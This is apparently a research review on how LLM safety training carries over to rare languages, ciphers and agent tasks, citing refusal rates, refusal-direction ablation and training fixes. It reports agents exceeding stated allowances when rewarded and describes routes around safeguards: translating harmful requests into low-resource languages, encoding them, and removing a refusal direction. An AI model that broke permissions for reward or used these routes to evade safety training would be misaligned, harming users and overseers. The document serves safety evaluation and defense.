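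In an example OpenAI published, o1 received a rot-13 request for help avoiding the police. It decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified what the user was asking for, compared this with the policy and refused. This suggests how safety training could apply to newly learned skills. Decoding put the request into plain English, where safety training is strongest, before o1 responded. Wei and colleagues had warned that a successor to GPT-4 might learn to follow instructions in rot-13. o1 did learn to read rot-13, and its safety training still applied in this case.

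OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its headline scores pool many kinds of request, so they don't show how o1 handled rare encodings. The method also depends on the model writing out the decoded request, or at least representing it in a way that triggers the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could convert base64 with no written steps, so a model can understand an encoded message without first writing it out in English. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that models that learned this kind of reasoning from a stronger model could still keep unsafe behavior from their own base model.

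Safety can even improve without new safety examples. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 67.7 on its developers' safety tests before reinforcement learning and 70.7 afterward, although the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The gain is small, and training on general chat may have rewarded some cautious answers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safe behavior never extends beyond the examples used to train it. Results across languages are also mixed, since some models refuse harmful requests almost as reliably when the requests are translated and others don't.

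### Learning from safe and unsafe teachers

So far, the support for the third premise has come from how developers teach safety. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the problem lies in safety itself. They study agents, which are systems that take a series of actions to complete a task. They argue that the best actions for doing a task safely can change more sharply from one task to the next than the best actions for simply doing it, which makes the safe actions harder to predict for a new task.

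Planning a drone's route is a rough analogy. In a clear sky, moving the destination a meter to the left barely changes the best route, but if a building is in the way, the same move may switch the best safe route from one side of the building to the other. A learner that has seen only destinations near the new one will do worse in the second case.

The theory expresses this with the Lipschitz constant, which measures the steepest change in a function's output for a given change in its input:

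Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖ over all pairs of different inputs a and b.

Here the input is a description of the task, and the output is the best controller, a rule that turns the system's current state into an action. Slutzky and colleagues analyze a simple system whose next state is

Ax + Bu + Dw,

where x is the current state, u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The matrices A, B and D set how strongly each one affects the next state. The task specifies how costly it is for each part of the state to be away from zero. The unsafe controller minimizes the average cost, while the safe controller minimizes the cost under the worst disturbance that the theory allows. Under certain conditions, they prove that

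Lip(safe) ≥ c × Lip(unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

R sets the penalty for acting, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R align. In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, which makes c equal to 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller's constant must be at least 4.9 times the unsafe one's. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.69 times, so the theorem doesn't rule out safety being the easier of the two to learn. In the simulations, the safe constant was consistently larger, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

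A steeper function is usually harder to learn from limited examples, but the theorem doesn't directly prove anything about errors on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which a student network imitated either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety.

In the first, the student flew a simulated four-rotor drone to a target position. One safe teacher steered around 25 forbidden cubes, and another had learned to cope with gusts whose force reached up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The student learned from flights to 30 targets and then had to fly to 10 new ones.

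In the second, a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, created and updated customer records in a web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. The rules included notifying the user before saving personal details and giving a warning before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The researchers trained the student on the teacher's actions in 24 kinds of task, without ever including the rules, and tested it on six other kinds.

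| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-records errors are the percentages of students' actions that differed from the teacher's. The quadcopter errors are the squared differences between the student's and teacher's actions, relative to the size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. In both settings, students copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they made much larger errors copying safe teachers than unsafe ones.

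These numbers measure how closely the models imitated their teachers and don't include accident rates. An error of 194 on the quadcopter scale is about 2 percent in squared terms, and the table doesn't show how often a drone entered a forbidden region. In the customer-records test, an action had to match the teacher's exactly, so a correct warning in different words would count as an error. Safe teachers write more warnings, which could explain some of the gap on new tasks, though the same scoring produced almost no gap on familiar tasks.

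It also matters that the student had to infer the rules from examples. The same seven rules applied to every kind of task, so a student that had read them might have carried them over more easily from one kind to another, which is the aim of deliberative alignment. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation and acknowledge that other kinds of training may behave differently.

In one study of agents, *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training did transfer. It reduced profitable rule-breaking on 24 new tasks, and it still worked when the researchers reworded the agents' permissions or replaced one overall allowance with separate limits for each account. The agents still did useful work and used broader permissions when they received them, so they hadn't just become more timid. Another test changed the names, documents and tools but kept the underlying rules about resources. This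 is closer to rewording a familiar problem than to posing a new one, which may be why the safety training carried over.

The theory also fits agents better than chatbots. A safe drone needs a different route for every target, but a chatbot can refuse every harmful request in much the same way. The hard part for the chatbot is recognizing the request. Slutzky and colleagues' results therefore make the third premise more plausible for agents doing new tasks, but they provide little evidence about a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar encoding.

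### A model with two frequencies

A simple calculation shows what the premises would imply if all three held. Let p be how often a form appears in the pretraining text and s how often it appears in the safety data. Let C(p) be the chance that the model can use the form, and S(s) the chance that safety training applies when the model does understand it. The risk that a harmful request in that form gets a harmful answer is then

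risk = C(p) × (1 − S(s)).

Here are four forms, from rare to common, with invented numbers:

| Form | Capability, C | Safety, S | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Uncommon | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Fairly common | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Very common | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Risk is low for the very rare form because the model can't read it, and low for the very common form because safety training covers it. Risk is highest for the forms in between. From the very rare form to the uncommon one, capability rises fifteenfold, while the chance that safety fails falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. From the fairly common form to the very common one, capability can increase only slightly, but the chance that safety fails drops from 0.40 to 0.02.

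A peak in the middle isn't evidence for the third premise, however. Even if safety kept pace with capability exactly, so that S equaled C for every form, the risk would be C × (1 − C), which is also highest in the middle. What the third premise adds is a higher peak at a more common form. The next table compares the original numbers with that case and two others:

| Form | Original risk | Safety equals capability | Safety is always 0.98 | Capability is always 0.99 |
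|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 0.02 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Uncommon | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Fairly common | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Very common | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The fourth column represents a model that decodes every request into plain English and then applies its safety rules equally well, whatever the request's original form. The peak disappears, and the risk rises with capability to a maximum of 0.02. Deliberative alignment would achieve this if it worked perfectly.

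The last column represents a model that can use nearly any form, perhaps by writing code to decode it, but whose safety training still depends on how often each form appeared in the safety data. The risk is now highest for the rarest forms. A model that gains skill through reasoning or tools could therefore be much safer or much less safe than the original numbers imply, depending on whether its safety training applies to what it decodes.

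The peak in the original numbers depends on three assumptions. The first is that forms that are common in pretraining are also more common in the safety data, though a developer could change this by adding examples of a neglected form. The second is that capability depends mainly on frequency, although difficulty matters too. The third is that a model either understands a request or doesn't, whereas real models often decode part of a message and guess the rest. A model that only partly decodes a request might miss the word that would have triggered a refusal, or miss so much that its answer is useless.

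The formula also gives the risk per harmful request in a given form, not the total harm. Far more people write in common languages than in obscure ciphers, so a 2 percent failure rate in plain English could produce more harmful answers than a 34 percent rate in a form hardly anyone uses. But someone trying to get around a model's safeguards can choose the form with the highest risk.

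## How far safety training carries to new languages, encodings and tasks

Safe behavior spreads unevenly beyond the forms that safety training covers. The best evidence comes from natural languages, because the amount of web text varies enormously between them and researchers can translate the same harmful request into each. Small open models refuse almost as reliably in German as in English, but far less reliably in Amharic or Tajik. Yet what they learn about harm in English carries over to other languages more than their refusals suggest. Researchers have tested encodings much less, and tests of agents have given mixed results.

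### Refusal rates by language

*English as Defense Proxy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two findings from 2023. One group found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Another found that such requests succeeded more often in languages with less training text.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured the pattern in 23 languages. They tested three small open models and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that served as a corpus proxy. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with more than 1 percent of the archive, 78.9 percent in languages with 0.1 to 1 percent, and 43.9 percent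 in languages with less than that. The six languages in the last group gave very different results. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.0 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 | 72.7 / 14.4 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 40.2 / 8.0 | 54.9 / 3.8 |
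| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 44.8 / 5.2 | 74.3 / 5.4 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 40.9 / 4.8 | 67.0 / 5.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 20.8 / 9.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 |

The refusal rate on harmless requests matters as much as the rate on harmful ones. Of the six languages, Qwen refused the most harmful requests in Yoruba, but it refused nearly as many harmless ones there, so its refusals had little to do with harm. Scarce training data doesn't determine the outcome, though. Gemma refused 86 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, not far below its average of 94.5 percent in the common languages.

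A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a harmless answer, because it may not have understood the request. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice knowledge exam in four of these languages. Scores ranged from 23 to 35 percent, and guessing among the four options would get about 25. Exam questions are much harder than plain requests, so the models may understand more than these scores suggest. Still, some of the gap probably reflects weak language skills rather than safety training that failed to carry over.

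Among the languages better represented in training data, frequency also does not predict in which ones models comply with more harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance rates for the same three models in 14 languages. Llama complied with 1.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 6.1 percent in Arabic and 10 percent in Thai, but 25 percent in Japanese, which has a larger share of the web than Arabic or Thai. Its rate was by far the highest in Yoruba, at 82.9 percent. Gemma's rate stayed below 8 percent in every language except Yoruba, where it reached 56.6 percent.

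Qwen3 8B, a newer model, shows a similar pattern. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it on a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The model gave harmful answers to between 9 and 14 percent of requests in Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, about 20 percent in Bengali and Javanese, and 95 percent in Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning on multilingual safety data cut the rate in Bengali from 22 to 9 percent, but left Swahili at 96 percent and raised Javanese from 20 to 36 percent.

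*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of this research, reports that most studies trace the gap to pretraining, which leaves safety-relevant knowledge concentrated in common languages. Experiments on the models' internal workings suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, models would be less safe in Swahili only because they are worse at Swahili, and we would not need to assume that safety spreads less readily than skill.

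### A shared direction for refusal

As a model reads a request, each layer of the network represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Work on English in 2024 had found that a single direction among these numbers largely controls whether a model refuses. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparing a model's activations on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones:

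r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

If r controls refusal, removing it from the activations should make the model comply, and adding it should make the model refuse.

A direction estimated in one language also worked in others. Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in every language tested and in models from four families. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already complied 57 percent of the time, compliance rose to 87 percent. Removing directions estimated in German, Chinese or Thai pushed compliance close to or above 90 percent across the other languages. The models therefore don't learn a separate way of refusing for each language. Safety training that is mostly in English changes something the models also use in other languages, which counts against any strong version of the third premise.

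Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little text, however. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. This table shows compliance in percent, with each column giving the language of the request:

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
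|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high numbers on the right are misleading, because the model complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik before anyone touched it. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room each intervention used up:

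Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Intervening with the English direction removed about four-fifths of the remaining refusals to Bashkir requests, since (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) is 0.81. For the Belarusian direction, this fraction is only 0.13. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English and made the model slightly less compliant in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safety don't reliably control refusal in any language. That seems right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent. Weak safety should also produce poor directions, because if a model almost never refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts won't contain much of whatever produces a refusal.

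Adding the English direction is the more relevant test for safety because it shows whether the model can still refuse in these languages when pushed to. Compliance fell from 25 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The shared mechanism carries over only partly to the rarest languages. These figures come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova checked the translations through her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. A clumsy translation could hide the harm in a request and make the model seem less safe than it is.

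### Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to distinguish the request from a harmless one, or it may have represented the two differently without that difference leading to a refusal. The answer would look the same in either case.

Wang and colleagues favored the first explanation. They found that harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters of activations in English and less distinct ones in other languages. But the separation they measured doesn't match the refusal rates well. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. Ivanova's separation scores for a different model matched that model's safety much more closely.

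Aziz and colleagues tested the two explanations directly. They took a harmfulness direction, v, from ten common languages, and gave each request a score:

s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the model's activation at the end of request x. A higher score means the request looks more like the harmful examples. They then asked how often a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 percent. In most of the 23 languages the figure was above 85 percent, and it remained far above chance even in the weakest case. Several languages with very low refusal rates had good separation. The second explanation must therefore account for many of the failures.

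Harmful and harmless requests both scored lower in the rare languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request scoring above 6. In English, harmful requests average 9 and harmless ones 2, so the model handles nearly all of them correctly. In Khmer, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones −1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but most harmful requests score below 6, so the model answers them. A cutoff of 2 would work well in Khmer. Consistent with this account, adding v to the activations restored many refusals, and the rarer languages needed a larger amount.

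The researchers used this to build a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier, trained on the common languages and on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, predicts whether each request is harmful. The system adds v if the prediction is harmful and removes it otherwise. Across the six rarest languages and three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. Without the target-language examples, the repair helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

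A third of harmful requests still got through, for reasons that differed by model. With Gemma, the classifier had nearly always mistaken the request for a harmless one. In about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the request and the system had added v, so a shifted cutoff can't explain those failures.

These results refine the third premise. A model's ability to represent harm seems to carry over fairly widely across languages, but its tendency to refuse on that basis carries over less. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, however, the model represented disguised requests much like harmless ones. Safety failures caused by unfamiliar languages may therefore need different remedies from those caused by unfamiliar disguises.

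### Teaching other languages from English

If English safety training partly carries over to other languages, developers may be able to extend it with little extra work. One approach starts with the reward model, which imitates human judgments to score a model's outputs during post-training. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reuse Your Rewards* that a reward model trained in one language can improve summaries and conversation in another, though they didn't test safety.

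In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 86,000 English comparisons between a better and a worse answer, and trained others on machine translations of the same data. They tested the models in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and included safety questions. On those questions, the English-trained models chose the better answer 83 to 89 percent of the time and beat the models trained in the test language in all eight comparisons, by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. On ordinary chat in Chinese, however, the English-trained models were 11 and 14 points worse. All four languages have plenty of training text, and machine translation may have weakened the models trained on the translated data, so the study doesn't show whether an English reward model would work in a language with little training text, such as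 Khmer.

Recognizing a safe answer is also easier than producing one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers the safe answer when it writes. Given a harmful request x, a safe answer y₁ and an unsafe answer y₂, they calculated

gap = log P(y₁ | x) / |y₁| − log P(y₂ | x) / |y₂|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length stops a long answer from looking improbable just because it is long. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Converted from logarithms, the typical token of the safe answer was nearly 5 times as probable as that of the unsafe answer in English, but only about 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The model had almost no preference.

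Their method trains the model to bring the gap in each language up to the English one. It minimizes

(β × gap in the target language − gap in English)²,

where β is a scaling factor and the English gap comes from the original model. A second term keeps the model's English activations close to what they were. The training data was 100 English examples and their translations into six languages. The table compares the results with standard preference tuning on the same data. The last three columns show the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

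| Language | Gap before training | Before training | Preference tuning | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

Standard tuning helped most in languages where the model was already fairly capable. It did not help in Swahili, although the data included as many Swahili examples as Chinese ones. Adding safety examples in a neglected language may therefore help little if the model knows the language poorly or the translations are bad. MPO did much better, but Bengali and Swahili remained the weakest languages.

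Before running tests that left the requests untranslated, Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of the request's language and the answer's language. With Llama 3 8B and the three rarest languages in their test (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), 18.8 percent of harmful requests succeeded when both request and answer were in the rare language. The rate was 13 percent when the request was in English and the answer in the rare language, and 2.9 percent when the request was in the rare language and the answer in English. Much of the weakness seems to lie in producing a refusal in the rare language, and safety data presumably contains few refusals in Javanese. This fits the broader finding that models have trouble writing improbable text.

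They therefore trained the model on English harmful requests that called for an answer in another language, each paired with a fixed refusal in that language. Combining fifty requests with ten languages gave 500 examples. They then tested the model on harmful requests written in those languages, which the training had never included. In the three rarest languages, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.1 to 0.1 percent, compared with 2 percent after training on translated requests. Accuracy on a multilingual exam fell from 47 to 44 percent, compared with 25 percent after training on translated requests, so the model hadn't learned to refuse everything. However, the exam doesn't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The training had also included refusals in every language tested.

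*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone didn't make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that a method using only common languages consistently did worse than one that also used text in less common ones. The new language has to appear somewhere in the training, even if only in the answers.

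### Judging a request after decoding it

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, trains a model to reason over written safety rules. Because the model can decode a request before judging it, this training could remove the need for safety examples for each new form of request.

OpenAI attributes many earlier safety failures to models having to answer immediately and to infer the rules from thousands of labeled examples. Other developers had used written rules before, but only to label or grade training data. The model never learned the text of the rules, so it couldn't consult them when it received a new kind of request. OpenAI reports that with the new method, o1 answered fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones.

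OpenAI's announcement includes only one coded example, the rot-13 request that o1 decoded and refused. A single transcript can't establish a refusal rate, and rot-13 is the most common shift cipher on the web. o1 also decoded improbable sentences much less reliably than ordinary ones, and a model that decodes a request incorrectly will apply its rules to the wrong request.

Experiments with other languages give the idea some independent support. Zhang and colleagues instructed models to think and answer in English whenever a request came in another language. In the three rarest languages, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.1 to 5.4 percent for Llama 3 and from 29.7 to 12.4 percent for an early DeepSeek model. The instruction also changed the language of the answer, which has a large effect of its own, so we can't tell how much thinking in English contributed. *Multilingual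 Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and rare languages but did little for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### Whether ciphers resemble rare languages

Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Aziz and colleagues studied refusal directions only in natural languages, and there are reasons to doubt that their findings carry over to ciphers. A cipher does resemble a language with very little training text. Both express familiar meanings in unfamiliar tokens, and a model's skill with either depends partly on how much of it appeared in pretraining.

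A rare language has more in common with other text than a cipher does. Belarusian, for example, shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian, and the model's refusals were far more reliable in Belarusian than in Bashkir or Tajik. Rot-13 text shares almost no words with other text, but an exact rule converts it back to English. Khmer has no such rule, so a model can judge a Khmer request in English only if it can translate Khmer.

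Comparing Tajik with Persian comes closest to a natural experiment on the effect of the alphabet. Speakers of the two languages can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one. Persian belongs to the middle group in Aziz and colleagues' study, where the models refused 79 percent of harmful requests on average. Ivanova's model refused only 8 percent in Tajik. This may mean that an unfamiliar alphabet can keep a model from using what it knows about a closely related language, much as a cipher might. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the two languages have different vocabularies.

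Safety training's effect is hardest to predict when a model can understand an encoding without writing out the decoding, as some can with base64. Its activations might separate harmful coded requests from harmless ones but give them all low scores, as in the rare languages. A modest adjustment could then fix much of the problem. Or the activations might mix the two kinds of request together, as in the tests of disguised requests, and the model would need to learn the distinction from scratch. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by measuring refusals alone.

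### Agents under changed rules

For agents, a new form can mean new permissions or a new kind of task. The theory that safe actions are harder to carry over than merely effective ones predicts that agents will have trouble acting safely in these cases. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* tested this directly and found that safety training worked well when permissions were reworded but less well as the tasks changed.

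The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In one type of task, the agent has computing jobs to finish and can send some of them to an outside service, up to a stated allowance. Nothing stops it from exceeding the allowance, and doing so gets more jobs done, so the best way to break the rule earns more reward than any way of keeping it. One version of the agent trained on this reward alone. The other lost a fixed penalty if it broke a rule at any point:

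reward = value of the work − λ × (1 if the agent broke a rule, otherwise 0).

In principle, keeping the rules pays whenever λ is larger than the extra reward available from breaking them. The study set λ to 1.

The test used 24 new tasks of this type, with three levels of restriction and two wordings of the permission. The original model broke a rule and gained from it in 10 of 288 attempts, compared with 135 after training on reward alone and one after training with the penalty.

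The next table counts every violation, profitable or not, and moves progressively further from that setting. The first four rows use agents trained on the computing tasks and a related budgeting task. In the last row, the agents trained only on repairing software and certifying the result:

| Test | Original model | Trained on reward alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall allowance, as in training | 27% | 75% | 8% |
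| A separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Release tasks whose rules change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| The same, with permission revoked and later restored | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Budgeting, after training only on software repair | 63% | 74% | 63% |

The transfer in the third row is the most impressive, because the penalty training included nothing like those tasks, in which the agent has to notice that a rule change has made an earlier test report or approval out of date. Results still depended on the setting. The penalty-trained agent finished the same task without a violation in 42 of 48 attempts when it was set in a warehouse, but in only 22 of 48 when it was set in a public service.

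Much less of the benefit remained when changing rules were combined with changing permissions. In the last row, the penalty training had eliminated violations on software repair (none in 48 attempts), but on budgeting the agent broke the rules exactly as often as the original model. It still avoided the increase that came from training on reward alone. These agents broke rules even though the prompt in every test stated the applicable ones in plain English.

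## Forecasting which encodings a model can use and where to test its safety

Evaluators can't test a model's safety in every language, cipher and set of rules, so they have to choose which to test. If skill follows frequency, they could use counts from a public corpus to estimate which forms a model can use before testing them. Under the two-frequency model, the forms to test first are those that the language model probably understands but its safety training probably left out.

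To make a forecast, an evaluator lists the variants of one procedure, counts how often each appears in the corpus, and measures the model's accuracy on some of them. The evaluator then fits a curve of accuracy against frequency, uses it to predict accuracy on the remaining variants, and tests those variants to measure the prediction error.

### Counting the variants

The variants should all require the same steps, as the 25 shift ciphers do, because otherwise differences in difficulty will distort the forecast. The evaluator also needs to count mentions of each variant under every name people use for it. Chan and colleagues combined "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." when they counted mentions of countries, and a count for rot-13 would have to include "ROT13" and "a shift of 13".

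The available search tools differ in what they count. *Infini-gram* can cover 5 trillion tokens, but it searches for tokens rather than letters. A capital letter or a leading space can change the tokens and therefore the count (*Counting Clues*, 2025), so users have to search for each version and combine the results. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches the raw text, which should suit coded messages better because they break into unusual tokens. Its index covers about 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025, and it counts a short string in less than half a second.

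Both tools miss explanations that use different words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by representing each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It finds phrases with similar words in the same order, even if a word is missing or added, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It should be good at finding descriptions of a cipher but not coded text, because scrambled words have no meaning to compare.

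Another approach is to look for the source of a model's answer in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in that data, including the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with altered variable names. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages of more than 15. Two messages in the same cipher usually share even less exact text.

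### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has eight variants of a cipher and gives a model 100 harmless messages in each. The evaluator fits a curve to four of the variants and keeps the other four to check it. With the invented numbers below, the best fit is

log-odds of a correct answer = −4.8 + 1.6 × log₁₀(count).

The model therefore has an even chance of decoding a message when the corpus contains 1,000 examples of the variant, and its odds of success rise about fivefold with each tenfold increase in examples. For a variant with 300 examples, log₁₀(300) is 2.48, which gives log-odds of −0.83, or 30 percent accuracy.

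| Examples in corpus | Used for | Forecast | Measured accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fitting | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 100 | Fitting | 17% | 15% | 2 |
| 1,000 | Fitting | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 10,000 | Fitting | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| 30 | Checking | 8% | 5% | 3 |
| 300 | Checking | 30% | 38% | 8 |
| 3,000 | Checking | 68% | 64% | 4 |
| 3,000, but with an extra step | Checking | 68% | 21% | 47 |

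The forecast's average error is 5 points for the first three variants in the check. Ignoring the counts and always predicting 39 percent, the average of the four fitted variants, would give an error of 20 points. The forecast's error could hardly be smaller, because with only 100 messages, chance can easily shift a measured accuracy by 5 points.

The last variant is as common as the one above it but requires an extra step. Including it raises the average error to 15.5 points, compared with 19.5 for always predicting 39 percent, so a single variant of a different difficulty is enough to remove most of the benefit of counting.

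Prabhakar and colleagues' regression for GPT-4's cipher scores avoids this problem by including difficulty as well as frequency. It captured the overall trend on held-out words, but those words used the same 25 shifts as the words in the fit, so this check doesn't show whether the regression works for new ciphers. Forecasting accuracy on a new cipher requires holding out whole variants, as in the example above.

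The test messages should also be new. Xu and colleagues searched web text for questions from 24 popular benchmarks and found heavy overlap in several, up to 40 percent for one reading test. A model may have memorized questions like these, and if they were used as test messages, its score would overestimate how well it can decode new ones.

### Reading, writing and reasoning

Knowing a cipher can mean being able to read it, write it or reason in it, and an evaluator needs a separate forecast for each. The evaluator tests reading by having the model decode a message into plain English, writing by having it encode a plain English message, and reasoning by having it solve a problem while writing its steps in the cipher.

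The scores can differ greatly, as GPT-4's did for decoding and encoding rot-13. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) found that models tend to reason better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data, but that they are worse at reasoning in a cipher than at translating it.

A model's ability to read an encoding matters most for choosing where to test refusals, because the model has to understand a harmful request before it can act on it. Its ability to write an encoding matters to developers who filter its answers, since the filter should be able to decode every form the model can write.

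### How many examples a model needs

Forecasting would be much easier if evaluators knew how often a variant must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. Chan and colleagues' experiments give a rough threshold for learning to compare countries, but only for one size of model.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for thresholds in models trained on ordinary text. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear formula could approximate how the model gets from the subject to the answer:

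o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the model's internal representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is its representation of the answer, such as the trumpet. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. To test the formula, they used it to edit the representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. If the edit worked more than 90 percent of the time, they considered the relation almost perfectly linear.

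Relations usually reached this level once their subjects and answers had appeared together often enough. On average, this took about 1,000 co-occurrences for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Reaching that count early or late in training made no difference. The smallest model needed the most examples, which agrees with the injection experiments, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

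These thresholds are for forming a neat internal representation, but a model can answer correctly without one. Given five solved examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. An evaluator who treated 1,000 co-occurrences as the minimum for competence would have missed this ability. The thresholds also concern facts, and we don't know whether procedures have similar ones.

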